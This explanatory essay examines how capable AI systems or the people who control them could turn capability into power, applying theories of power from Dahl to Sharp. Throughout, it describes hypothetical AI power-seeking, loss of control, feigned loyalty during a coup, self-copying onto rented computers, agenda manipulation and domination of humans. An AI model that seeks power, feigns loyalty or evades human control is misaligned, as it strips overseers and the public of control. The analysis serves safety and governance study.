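# How highly capable AI systems could turn capability into power

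## What it means to turn capability into power

An AI system can be very good at many tasks and still control nothing. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance therefore ask how skill at tasks turns into control over resources, decisions and what people want. They also ask whether the AI system or the people who direct it end up with that control. To answer these questions, they draw heavily on political science, economics and history.

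A mathematical result from November 2026 shows the gap between ability and control. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the American AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several proof-checkers a day after the announcement (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

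Claude gains no property from the proof and has no say in what happens next. A private foundation controls the $1 million prize for the problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) welcomes the formally verified proof but says that acceptance also requires human understanding, and it defends an "unhurried" evaluation. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, says it has not yet settled who should get the credit, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想，百万美元奖金该给谁成难题*, 2026).

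A planning officer in a small town can refuse to sign a permit and so stop a developer who has far more money and far better engineers, even if the officer is slow and wrong about drainage. The officer's power comes with the post. The law requires the permit, courts enforce the law, and banks will not lend against an unlawful building.

### The basic terms

Capability is what an AI system can do when it has a task, access and tools. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) treats capability as technological potential, whose consequences depend on the organisations, markets and rules around it. The paper writes the link between capability and productivity as C → P, where the arrow means "makes possible", not "guarantees". Capability likewise makes power possible but does not guarantee it.

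A power resource is anything someone can use to influence outcomes or people, such as money, computing capacity, information, weapons, or positions of authority. Power is the ability to get results with these resources. It takes two forms: power-to, the ability to bring about outcomes, and power-over, the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. A firm whose AI system designs a better battery gains power-to. It gains power-over once carmakers need the battery badly enough to accept terms they would have refused. Theorists disagree about whether power also includes deciding which questions come up, or shaping what people want.

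A conversion channel is a route by which capability becomes power, such as earning money or persuading people. Friction is anything that slows or blocks that route, such as a rule, an institution, a rival or a physical limit. One small example is the identity check that a cloud company runs before it rents out computers. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) noted that models could not reliably pass such checks, which an AI system would have to do to copy itself onto rented machines.

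The controller of an AI system is the person or organisation whose instructions it follows. In September 2026, OpenAI was the controller of about 10,000 AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps) that spent 88 hours solving a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) puts the cost of computing and electricity at $10 million or more. The agents supplied the capability, while OpenAI had the money and computers and chose not to seek the Clay Institute's prize for the problem.

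### Power for the AI system, or power for its controllers

An AI system gains power for its own ends when it collects resources or influence while pursuing a goal that its developers and users did not intend. The phrase "for its own ends" does not imply that the system is conscious or has desires. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the usual reason to expect such behaviour, which is that having more resources, staying in operation and keeping options open help with almost any goal. A system that manages a company's supply chain could therefore gather control because control makes deliveries more efficient. The same work classifies a person's use of AI to gain power separately, as misuse.

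Bengio and colleagues call the first danger "loss of control", meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They say this requires a system that has the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to do so, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026, they judged that the systems of the time were not capable enough, and reported that experts disagreed widely about whether loss of control is plausible at all.

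People who control an AI system can gain power through it even if it has no unintended goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that surveillance, prediction, persuasion and automated decision support can extend the influence of whoever runs them, even when the technology behaves exactly as its operators intend. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) says the greatest risk of someone attempting to gain power this way comes from leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

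In both cases, AI systems have to do important work in important places, and people outside the arrangement lose their say. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, observes that some of the dynamics that could let a misaligned AI system (one whose goals conflict with what people intended) seize power could also serve the humans who control AI. Both cases also face many of the same obstacles. The profile acknowledges that very good AI does not automatically put anyone in charge of an important institution, because the people already in charge will fight to stay there.

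The two dangers differ in motive. It is easy to understand why a politician or an executive might want more power, but the claim that an AI system would gather power against its developers' intentions depends on what training produces and needs its own evidence. Better methods for making AI systems follow instructions would reduce the danger of an AI system gathering power for itself. They could leave the danger of a person using AI to take power unchanged, or make it worse, since a would-be autocrat needs an obedient system. Forethought holds that the risk of a coup exists whether or not developers learn to align AI systems with a chosen goal.

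Controllers and AI systems also differ in legal standing. A controller can open a bank account, sign a lease, sue a rival and run for office, while an AI system generally needs a person or company to do these things for it, or has to pose as one. This gives controllers an early advantage in every channel that depends on property, contracts or public office.

Trust also differs between the cases. Controllers start with the trust their office or firm already has, but must rely on the system to obey them. A system with unintended goals keeps its access only while people believe it is doing what they asked. The cases can therefore overlap. Forethought describes a leader who stages a coup with AI systems that only appear loyal. The coup might succeed for a while, until the systems take power themselves. If the leader had replaced the human staff by then, few people would be left to stop the systems.

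People can also lose control without anyone gaining it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish "passive" loss of control, in which society relies so heavily on AI systems for decisions that human control erodes without any system working to undermine it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that one party sometimes gains control at another's expense, as when a government restricts speech and voters lose some of their control over it, but that several parties can also lose control at once. The paper adds that systems built on humans are less likely to have correlated failures, a protection that shrinks as AI systems take over the work. Evidence that people are losing influence therefore doesn't by itself show that an AI system or a company has gained it.

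### The channels

Six channels connect capability to power, and both AI systems and their controllers could use them:

- Earning and owning: an AI system does paid work, trades or invents, and the proceeds buy computing capacity, labour or influence.
- Gaining access to computer systems: by permission or by intrusion, an AI system gets the credentials to read, copy or command machines that it could not reach before.
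- Persuading: an AI system changes what voters, customers or officials believe, and so changes what they do.
- Receiving decisions: an organisation lets an AI system settle matters that a person used to settle, such as who gets a loan or which posts a reader sees.
- Becoming indispensable: an organisation comes to depend on an AI system so heavily that it can no longer afford to switch it off or to refuse the supplier's terms.
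- Replacing people: AI systems take over from the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation force and government need, and who can at present refuse it.

The fourth channel is easy to underrate because nobody has to seize anything. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which treats AI systems as actors in society, argues that an AI system in effect makes a decision whenever its output allocates an opportunity or closes off an alternative, since other people then have to choose from the options that remain. On this view, a ranking or a risk score already carries some power, even when a person nominally approves it.

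The sixth would change the most if it opened fully. Forethought points out that even dictators rely on others to fight, administer and produce, and that this dependence spreads power through society. According to 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Whoever leads an undertaking of that size has to persuade many people that it is worthwhile, or at least acceptable, but would not have to with an AI workforce.

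Gains through one channel can also make gains through another easier. 80,000 Hours expects wealth to buy political influence, political influence to bring more wealth and more control over information, and a confused public to make both wealth and influence easier to get. It also lists forces that work against this, including competition that gives everyone access to good models and a possible increase in the number of leading AI companies. Taking over one institution would still fall far short of total control, since no single institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions.

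### AI in December 2026

This depends less on AI systems becoming more capable than it did a year ago. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that take an expert around 12 hours. The figure for its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier, was about five hours. The 12-hour estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

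METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

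Ordinary office work shows a similar gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Even so, AI use has spread quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. Over half the population used AI in some countries, but the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

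The weak spots are relevant because judgement may well matter more in politics than in mathematics. But for a growing range of work, capability is no longer what limits AI systems. A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis is more than capable of most of a planning office's work, but it lacks the authority to sign the permit. Whether it ever gets that authority or an effective substitute depends on the channels through which capability becomes power and on the friction in them.

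### What can count as evidence

No AI system has yet seized power over a society, so all the evidence on whether one could, or whether people could use one to do so, is indirect. Theories of power help to decide what would count as a gain in power. Formal models derive power-seeking, or a loss of bargaining power, from stated assumptions, and their conclusions hold only as far as those assumptions do. The historical record of coups and conquests shows in detail how small groups took control and how often they failed, but those groups had to work with human followers.

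Experiments come closer to the technology itself, but they usually isolate one channel, such as persuasion, under conditions the researchers set. Bengio and colleagues warn that tests before release often fail to predict how AI systems behave in use. Observing deployed systems, and the companies and governments that run them, avoids this problem but can record only the power they hold so far. Forecasts address the future directly but rest on the forecasters' judgement.

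*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes a standard that applies to all of this material. Concentrated power alone does not show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow, so anyone who predicts either has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction, such as courts, elections, rivals or an off switch, would fail.

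## Rival theories of power and what each would count

Political scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s over what power is. Their definitions overlap but differ on whether an AI system that advises people without commanding anyone has power.

Suppose a finance ministry uses an AI system to draft its budget options. The ministry's budget office writes the system's instructions, which makes that office the controller. The finance minister decides most questions alone, and a committee of three other ministers votes on the disputed ones. The system cannot sign documents or spend money.

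### Getting someone to act differently

The usual starting point is power-over. *The Concept of Power* (1957), by the political scientist Robert Dahl, defines it as a relation in which A gets B to do something B would not otherwise do. A man who stands on a street corner and orders drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A police officer who turns drivers off their usual route does have power over them.

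The amount of power, M, is the difference between two probabilities:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, and p₂ is the probability of the same response if A does not act. If the minister approves a spending plan with probability 0.7 when the AI system recommends it, and with probability 0.4 when she gets no recommendation, M is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. M is 0 when the recommendation makes no difference, and 1 when the minister always approves recommended plans and never approves them otherwise.

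M can also be negative. If the minister distrusts the system so much that its support lowers a plan's chances, the system has what Dahl calls negative power, like a father whose request to mow the lawn makes his son go swimming. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, pointed out that anyone who foresees such a reaction can exploit it by asking for the opposite of what they want.

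A value of M is hard to interpret without knowing what it applies to. Dahl also asks for the base of A's power (the resources behind it), the means by which A uses them, and the scope (the set of responses A can affect). In the ministry, the base would include the system's access to spending records and its reputation for accuracy, the means would be a written recommendation, and the scope would be the approval of spending plans. Dahl found no valid way to combine scope, the number of people affected and the change in probability into one scale. So there is no general answer to whether a system with an M of 0.3 over office furniture has more power than an official with an M of 0.1 over pensions.

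To measure M, the ministry would have to withhold the recommendation from some randomly chosen plans and compare the approval rates. A precise estimate would take many decisions. If the minister approved 14 of 20 plans with a recommendation and 8 of 20 without one, the estimate would be 0.3, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.59. With 200 plans in each group and the same approval rates, it would run from about 0.21 to 0.39.

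Counting how often the minister follows the advice would not measure the AI system's power. Dahl met this problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence on the Senate. They had to use the senators' final votes, because nobody had recorded what each senator did beforehand. A senator who guessed how the majority would vote, and voted with it, would therefore rank at the top. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. The same problem arises with an AI system that perfectly predicts which plans the minister will approve and recommends those. She approves every plan it recommends and none that it advises against, yet M is zero because she would have made the same decisions without it.

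Dahl confined power to relations among people, including groups, offices and governments, so on his definition the 0.3 belongs to whoever acts through the system. But the arithmetic works whether or not A is human, and whatever A intends. One could look for the budget office's share by varying its instructions to the system. If telling the system to favour roads makes the minister approve more road plans, the office has power over her. An effect that stays the same whatever the office writes comes from the system or its developers.

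According to Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl later tied influence to the preferences of A, the actor exercising it. On that view, an AI system would have influence of its own only if it had something like a preference about the outcome.

### Deciding what comes up for decision

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied who got their way in New Haven, Connecticut, on urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations. Different people were most influential on each issue, which suggested that no single elite ran the city. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz replied that political scientists like Dahl saw only one of power's two faces. Studies like his can detect decision power (getting one's way on an open question) but can miss agenda power (settling which questions and options anyone considers).

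Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, called the exercise of agenda power "nondecision-making", in which a community's dominant values, rules of procedure or existing power relations stop a grievance from becoming an issue. In an example they took from a study of a small American town, school administrators had serious grievances. The administrators knew that rural values prevailed and that the town settled everything by unanimous vote, so they kept quiet and nobody had to turn them down.

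Something similar could happen in the ministry. Suppose the AI system gives requests for public housing low scores three years running, and the housing department stops submitting them. The minister never refuses a housing plan, because none reaches her. An experiment on the plans that do reach her would not detect the system's effect on which plans are submitted.

Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept of nondecisions had not become a useful tool and that ordinary analysis of decisions could do everything it was meant to do. Bachrach and Baratz answered in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975) that Debnam contradicted himself, since he held both that researchers could observe nondecisions by analysing decisions and that nondecisions were nonevents, which nobody can observe. They had already conceded in 1963 that a nondecision is invisible, but argued that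 a researcher can still find the unspoken grievance and the rules and values that keep it from being raised. This works in the housing department as long as someone there still wants the houses and will say so in an interview.

Debnam also argues, more persuasively, that the concept mixes covert control by particular people with a general bias in how an institution works. If the budget office told the system to leave out any wealth tax, the office has agenda power. If the system leaves it out because past budgets never contained one, the option is just as absent, but it is much less clear that anyone holds the power. An investigator would need the system's instructions and discarded drafts to tell the cases apart. A list of options from outside economists would show what was missing.

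Agenda power can be decisive even when every option is on the table. Suppose the committee has money for only one of three things: roads, schools or a tax cut. Its members rank them as follows:

- Transport minister: roads, schools, tax cut
- Education minister: schools, tax cut, roads
- Trade minister: tax cut, roads, schools

Roads beat schools by two votes to one, schools beat the tax cut by two to one, and the tax cut beats roads by two to one. The majority's preferences run in a circle. If the committee votes on one pair and then puts the winner against the remaining option, the order of the votes determines the result.

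| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads or schools | Roads | Roads or tax cut | Tax cut |
| Schools or tax cut | Schools | Schools or roads | Roads |
| Tax cut or roads | Tax cut | Tax cut or schools | Schools |

If the ministers vote sincerely, the option that enters last wins. An AI system that drafts the order of business could therefore choose any of the three outcomes without changing anyone's preferences. Tactical voting doesn't remove this power. If roads face schools first, the transport minister can see that roads would then lose to the tax cut, which she likes least, so she votes for schools, and schools win. When all three ministers vote this way, each order still produces a different winner.

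Setting the order of the votes lets the drafter choose the winner only when majority preferences run in a circle. If one option beats each of the others head to head, it wins in any order, and the drafter can stop it only by leaving it off the list.

Dahl's formula can measure this kind of power. If the usual order would have led to roads and the system's order leads to the tax cut, the probability of a tax cut rises from 0 to 1, so M is 1. This supports Baldwin, who argues that the 1957 definition covers agenda control and that the dispute was about how to measure power. He notes that Dahl showed how to derive about 14,000 types of influence.

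In another respect, Bachrach and Baratz define power more narrowly than Dahl. They count B's compliance as a result of power only if B fears a penalty. Someone who complies because a command seems reasonable by their own values is responding to authority, and someone who complies without noticing that anybody wants anything of them is being manipulated. If a minister follows the AI system's advice because its reasoning looks sound, the minister is recognising its authority, and none of the M of 0.3 would be power in their sense. The budget office would have power over the housing department if it threatened to cut the department's funds and the department gave in.

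### Shaping what people want

Bachrach and Baratz looked for grievances that people kept to themselves. Steven Lukes, a political and social theorist, argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that power can also prevent grievances from forming. He called decision power the first dimension of power and agenda power the second, and added preference power as a third, which shapes what people believe and want so that no conflict arises. In *Nobody to Shoot?*, a later exchange with Hayward, Lukes describes it as influencing people's desires, beliefs and judgements in ways that work against their interests.

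The three forms of power can follow one another. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) cites John Gaventa's study of mine-owners and miners in Appalachia. The owners first won the open fights, then controlled which issues came up. Eventually the miners acquiesced.

Suppose that for ten years every draft in the ministry ranks spending plans by their effect on public debt. Officials who started out caring about hospitals or flood defences come to think that a good budget is simply one with low debt. By then the minister may approve low-debt plans with probability 0.7 whether or not the system recommends them. M measured that year would be 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, but on Lukes's view the power behind those drafts could be greater than ever. Detecting it would require recording the officials' priorities before the system arrived, following them for years and comparing them with those of officials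 in similar ministries that did not use the system.

Even a clear change in priorities would not show that power had been exercised, because people also change their minds for good reasons. Lukes has to show that, without the power, they would have thought and acted in line with their "real" interests. Critics called this idea unempirical and paternalist. One of his own cases, the steel town of Gary, Indiana, shows the difficulty. Residents there put up with badly polluted air, and Lukes treated clean air as their real interest on the assumption that they could have it without losing their jobs. Baldwin objects that this assumption is the central issue, since a steelworker has an interest in both clean air and a job. Similarly, a citizen may want low public debt as a taxpayer and a new hospital as a patient.

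In the book's second edition (2005), Lukes conceded that people have several interests, which can conflict, and that power over others can benefit those subject to it, as when a teacher makes pupils learn. His definition still required power to serve its holder's interests. Baldwin would remove interests from the definition. Following Dahl, he argues that power and interests can be defined separately without losing anything worth saying about them, and that researchers can then investigate whether power serves its holder.

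The political scientist Keith Dowding offers a more testable notion of interests. According to Lukes and Haglund, he holds that people can misjudge their interests because they have a fact wrong or because they lack an option that someone could create. One could tell the ministry's officials what independent economists think of the debt forecasts, or show them a budget with both lower debt and more hospital beds, and see whether their priorities change. Experiments on AI persuasion can likewise show that a conversation changed someone's opinion. Neither method covers everything Lukes had in mind because, as Lukes and Haglund point out, power may have extinguished a desire or kept it from ever arising.

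In *Lukes on power*, the philosopher Daniel Little doubts that "dimensions" is the right word for Lukes's dimensions of power, because they are more like tools in a kit than separate quantities that add up to a total. His more basic complaint is that Lukes says very little about the social mechanisms that allow some groups but not others to use these tools.

Lukes also conceded that he had confused power with its exercise. His 1974 definition described what happens when A affects B against B's interests. In 2005 he accepted that power is a capacity that its holder may never use. A budget office that could rewrite the AI system's instructions without anyone noticing would have power even in years when it didn't change them. Past budgets would not reveal this power, so an auditor would have to find out who can change the instructions and then make a harmless change to see whether anyone notices.

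### Resources, luck and structures

The philosopher Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, also treats power as an ability, distinct from the resources it rests on. A ministry could buy the best AI system in the world and still make the same decisions. Bachrach and Baratz suggest that the United States may have mistaken the instruments of power for power itself when it sent large amounts of arms to Chiang Kai-shek's government during the Chinese civil war.

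Getting what you want does not prove that you have power either. The political philosopher Brian Barry, whose account Lukes and Haglund summarise, defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try. Suppose the budget office wants the spending plan approved and has a 0.7 chance of success if it tries. If the minister would have approved the plan with probability 0.4 anyway, the office's luck is 0.4 and its decisiveness is 0.3.

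Even decisiveness depends on who the minister is. Barry therefore measures power by how much opposition someone can overcome, and Dowding holds that an actor's power stays the same when other people's preferences change. To measure power in their sense, one would need to know how the office fares under friendly, indifferent and hostile ministers.

Dowding adds that some groups are "systematically lucky", because the way society works gives them what they want without their having to act. His main example is the owners of capital, whom governments avoid upsetting for electoral reasons. He proposes that a group is powerful, rather than merely lucky, if it can respond when someone challenges its interests. By this test, the company that supplies the ministry's AI system was merely lucky if it can do nothing when the ministry threatens to cancel the contract.

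Lukes and Haglund think this stretches the idea of luck too far. Investors constrain politicians through their normal business, whether or not they mean to. Their power also differs between countries because of past political choices, as a comparison with Scandinavia's social democracies shows. Calling investors' position luck hides those choices. Dowding's test still seems useful for finding out who has power at a given moment, but it can't explain how the ministry came to depend on the supplier.

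Unlike all these writers, the political scientist Clarissa Hayward does not assume that power has a holder. In her exchange with Lukes, she discusses housing in American cities. A landlord who turns away black tenants clearly has power over them. But when middle-class families moved to the suburbs, each for its own reasons, they eroded the cities' tax base and left poorer residents with worse housing and schools, though hardly anyone intended this. Hayward argues that the study of power should include such constraints if they are social in origin, affect people unequally and could be changed.

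Lukes replies that this is structure, and that power requires someone who could have acted otherwise. He fears that without this condition, powerful people will escape responsibility by blaming the system. He points to US officials who cited constitutional limits to explain their slow response when Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005.

The title of their exchange comes from John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*. A tenant farmer threatens to shoot the man who has come to bulldoze his house. The driver says that his orders come from the bank, that the bank's orders come from the East, and that there may be nobody to shoot.

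AI systems could make such chains longer. Suppose the finance, transport and health ministries all use systems that learned from decades of public spending. A poor region got little investment in the past, so each system forecasts low returns there and ranks the region's projects near the bottom. The officials blame the system, its supplier blames the data, and the data record decisions by people who have since retired. Hayward would count the region's disadvantage as an effect of power and compare what different regions receive. Lukes would look for someone who could change the ranking. He would call a minister powerful if she could order a different method but failed to, because she would be responsible for the result.

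If no minister could change it, because nobody understands the systems well enough or can do without them, then nobody has power here in Lukes's sense, although the region still loses. That would be close to the passive loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe.

People disagree about power partly because they use the concept for different purposes. Lukes recounts three that Morriss lists. The first is to find out who can bring about an outcome, as when the CIA, in Barry's example, needs to know whom to bribe. The second is to decide whom to hold responsible. The third is to judge how far a society leaves its citizens free from the power of others and able to meet their own needs. Dahl's measure is well suited to finding out who can sway the minister. Lukes's insistence on an agent helps when assigning responsibility, and Hayward's approach helps when judging the budget system as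 a whole.

### When one party's gain is another's loss

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales shows that humans need not lose power if AI systems gain it. The argument that they must uses "power" in two senses. Illegitimate power-over does come at someone's expense, because it is held over another person. But AI systems are usually expected to seek power because resources help with almost any goal, and this is a reason to expect them to seek power-to, the ability to achieve their goals. One party can gain power-to while others gain it as well. A researcher who cures cancer may get rich, and the patients can do more with their lives too. Likewise, a system that can estimate the costs of a thousand budgets in an afternoon may leave the minister able to do more than before.

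On some definitions of power, a gain by an AI system does imply a loss for humans. Riker compared five formal measures of power and found that in some of them power only changes hands. One is the index that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik devised for voting bodies. It lists every order in which the members could join a coalition and gives each member the share of orders in which their vote secures a majority. In the committee of three ministers, each has a share of 1/3. If the AI system became a fourth member with an equal vote, and a motion needed three votes to pass, everyone's share would be 1/4. The ministers' combined share would fall from 1 to 3/4, and the system would gain the missing 1/4. Dahl's measure has no fixed total, and power can be zero between every pair of people. The inference from AI gains to human losses therefore holds for votes and other shares of a fixed whole, but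 not for power in general.

Bales assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power and that their goals will not include respect for human flourishing. He distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment and asks what else would have to be true for AI power to lead to each.

AI systems dominate humans when they have illegitimate power over them. Power over others can be legitimate, as when a basketball coach directs players with their consent and for their benefit. Bales thinks that AI systems in charge of vital military and economic systems would plausibly be able to dominate people, so he focuses on whether they would. They would need a reason, such as wanting human labour or to stop humans from switching them off.

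This requires capabilities in a middle range, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. Weak systems could not control people, while very strong ones might have little to gain from human work and little to fear from human resistance. The zone may not exist at all if any system able to overpower humanity would already have no use for people. The case for domination is simplest if force also works better than trade, but often it may not, because it invites retaliation and humans could ally with other AI systems against the aggressor.

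Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build good everyday lives, which includes getting food and shelter, forming relationships and finding meaning. A budget that left people unable to pay for food would do this on a small scale without giving anyone an order. The Goldilocks zone is therefore unnecessary here, as AI systems could ruin lives just by taking what people need to live. But the systems would have to acquire resources in ways that deprive others, which a better mining technique, for instance, might not do. They would also need what Bales calls broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales, such as making as much money as possible. Systems with modest goals would need only modest resources, although a very large number of them might still use up too much.

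Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. This form, too, depends mainly on broadly scoped goals, because a system with a narrow task has little reason to steer society as a whole. The AI systems would also need enough power over people, or control of enough resources, to do so. People could be disenfranchised and still live well. In one of Bales's scenarios, humans keep most of the Earth's resources but have no say in the civilisation that AI systems build across the rest of the galaxy.

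Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems are far more capable than humans and pursue power without limit to serve broad goals. He considers the existing arguments for those premises speculative and the question unsettled.

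## Why ability and resources often fail to become power

Bales's argument starts from AI systems that have already acquired substantial power. Acquiring that power is harder than it may seem, because even countries with enormous resources often fail to get their way. The United States had nuclear weapons and the world's largest economy, and still lost in Vietnam. Baldwin called this the "paradox of unrealized power" in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979). A small country can also have great influence, as Israel does on American foreign policy.

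### A bad player or the wrong game

Baldwin uses card games to compare two explanations for why a country with ample resources might lose. One is that it played a good hand badly, for example because it had bombs but lacked the will to use them, or had tanks but lacked the skill. The other is that it held an excellent bridge hand in a poker game, meaning that its resources were real but suited to a different contest.

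Baldwin prefers the wrong-game explanation, mainly because blaming bad play can excuse any mistaken estimate. If a country rated as very powerful loses, an analyst can always say that its leaders were clumsy or timid. Baldwin would include skill and commitment in the estimate from the start. He would also consider the target, since a threat to beat up a masochist will fail however well it is delivered.

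An analyst can misuse the wrong-game explanation too, by deciding after a defeat that the game was the wrong one. Either explanation can be tested only if the analyst says beforehand who is trying to get whom to do what, and which resources should help.

Ray Cline, a former deputy director of the CIA, took nearly the opposite approach. He gave each country a single score for perceived power:

P = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

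One formula for national power combines population and territory, economic capability, military capability, strategic purpose and the will to pursue a national strategy. It gave the Soviet Union a score of 67.5 and the United States 35. Baldwin objects that such a formula largely ignores whom a country is trying to influence, and about what. The same objection applies to reading a general index of AI capabilities as a ranking of power.

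### Scope, domain and fungibility

Baldwin says a description of power should specify its domain (the people or organisations someone can affect) as well as its scope (what it covers). The planning officer's domain is everyone who wants to build in the town, and the scope is what they build. The officer can't tell them how to vote, and builders in the next town can ignore the officer.

Even money is limited in both domain and scope. Baldwin notes in *Money and Power* (1971) that an American quarter will not work in a French vending machine, which is a limit of domain. Money is also limited in scope, since most people's money cannot buy atomic bombs or certain kinds of friendship.

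Money is still far more fungible than political resources, because its holder can exchange it for other resources with little loss of value. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory, but a government that can deter a nuclear attack has no comparable way to trade some of that ability for leadership of poorer countries, because politics has no common currency for pricing them. Baldwin expects time, information and a reputation for credible threats or promises to be useful in many situations, but none of them is nearly as fungible as money.

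Some resources become liabilities in the wrong contest. A candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would certainly lose. Having nuclear weapons also makes it harder for a country to get one of its citizens chosen as UN Secretary-General.

Skill at mathematics gives an AI system influence over what mathematicians believe about a conjecture. Skill at writing code can help it earn money or break into computers. Neither skill will do much to persuade a planning committee that thinks a building is ugly. Coding skill can also reduce a system's power. For example, a bank may refuse to connect the system to its payment network because the system is so good at finding security flaws.

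*Three Notions of "Power"* (2024), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the ability to immunise people against smallpox does not easily turn into the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis. General-purpose AI models weaken this point, because the same model can work on proofs, software and medical questions. But a model can be useful in many contests without winning them, and each contest has its own gatekeepers.

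Baldwin recommends assuming that a resource works only in particular situations until evidence shows otherwise. On that assumption, an AI system's success at persuading voters would be weak evidence that it could run an army. Earning money is a partial exception, because the money can pay for attempts in many other contests.

### Four sources of power

The sociologist Michael Mann classifies power by the kind of organisation behind it. *Sources of power*, a summary of his model on a University of Sussex website, draws on his 1986 book. Mann distinguishes four sources:

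- Ideological power comes from organising knowledge and meaning, as churches do.
- Economic power comes from organising how people extract, produce, distribute and consume goods.
- Military power comes from organising violence.
- Political power comes from the state's central regulation of life within its territory.

The sociologist G. William Domhoff stresses on his website, Who Rules America, that each kind of power can turn into the others. Religious power can raise armies, for example, and economic power can become political power. He compares power to energy, which also has no single basic form.

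The comparison is compatible with Baldwin's view. Coal can become electric light only if someone builds a power station, and one kind of power also needs a means of conversion to become another. The rich developer in the small town has economic power but needs political power to get the permit. The developer could pay for the campaigns of friendly council candidates, who could then appoint a more helpful planning officer. But voters could reject those candidates, the new councillors could break their word, or a court could overturn the permit.

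People can have a great deal of one kind of power and little of another. *Three Notions of "Power"* describes Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424. Foreign envoys brought him gifts and made a show of submission, but he often sent them home with gifts worth more than theirs. The essay infers that his authority gave him little bargaining power. His gifts could also have been payment for the submission, in which case he was converting wealth into prestige. Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, presumably became very rich when Facebook bought the company for $1 billion in 2012, but he commanded only 13 employees.

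Mann's list helps identify missing steps in claims about AI. A model that earns billions gives its owner economic power. Anyone who predicts that the owner will therefore control a government has to explain which officials would accept the owner's money or follow the owner's orders, and why.

### Power that depends on obedience

Gene Sharp, a leading theorist of nonviolent resistance, held that all political power rests on such cooperation. Sharp (1980) argues in *Social Power and Political Freedom* that rulers have no more power in their own bodies and minds than anyone else, so the rest of their power must come from other people. He rejects the idea that a regime is like a granite mountain, which only explosives can move.

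*The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Sharp, 1990) lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, people who obey and assist, their skills and knowledge, intangible factors such as habits of obedience, material resources, and sanctions. All six depend on cooperation. Even sanctions require police to carry them out and a public that fears them. If enough people stop cooperating and hold out despite punishment, the ruler loses power. Sharp stresses that people must act together, through independent bodies such as churches, occupational groups and local governments. Coups are one test of his claim, since plotters need soldiers and officials to obey them.

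Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, objects that society doesn't divide neatly into rulers and subjects. In a bureaucracy, nearly everyone has both superiors and subordinates. Technology also affects who can refuse to cooperate, because a community that can feed itself can hold out longer than one that relies on distant suppliers. Martin still considers Sharp's theory far more useful to activists than theories of social structure.

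McGuinness (1993), in *Gene Sharp's theory of power*, doubts that consent explains men's power over women, because some of that power rests on violence and because marriage and civil society developed without treating women as full individuals who could give or refuse consent. She also discusses two exceptions, proposed by Lipsitz and Kritzer in 1975, to the idea that rulers need the population's cooperation. A ruler who wants only land or minerals can kill or expel the few people who live there, and an occupier who brings enough people can manage without the locals' help.

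In both cases, as McGuinness acknowledges, the ruler still needs followers. AI systems and robots that replaced those followers could supply labour, skills and sanctions, three of Sharp's six sources of power, without anyone's consent. But as long as people ran the chip factories and power stations that these systems depend on, those people could still refuse to cooperate.

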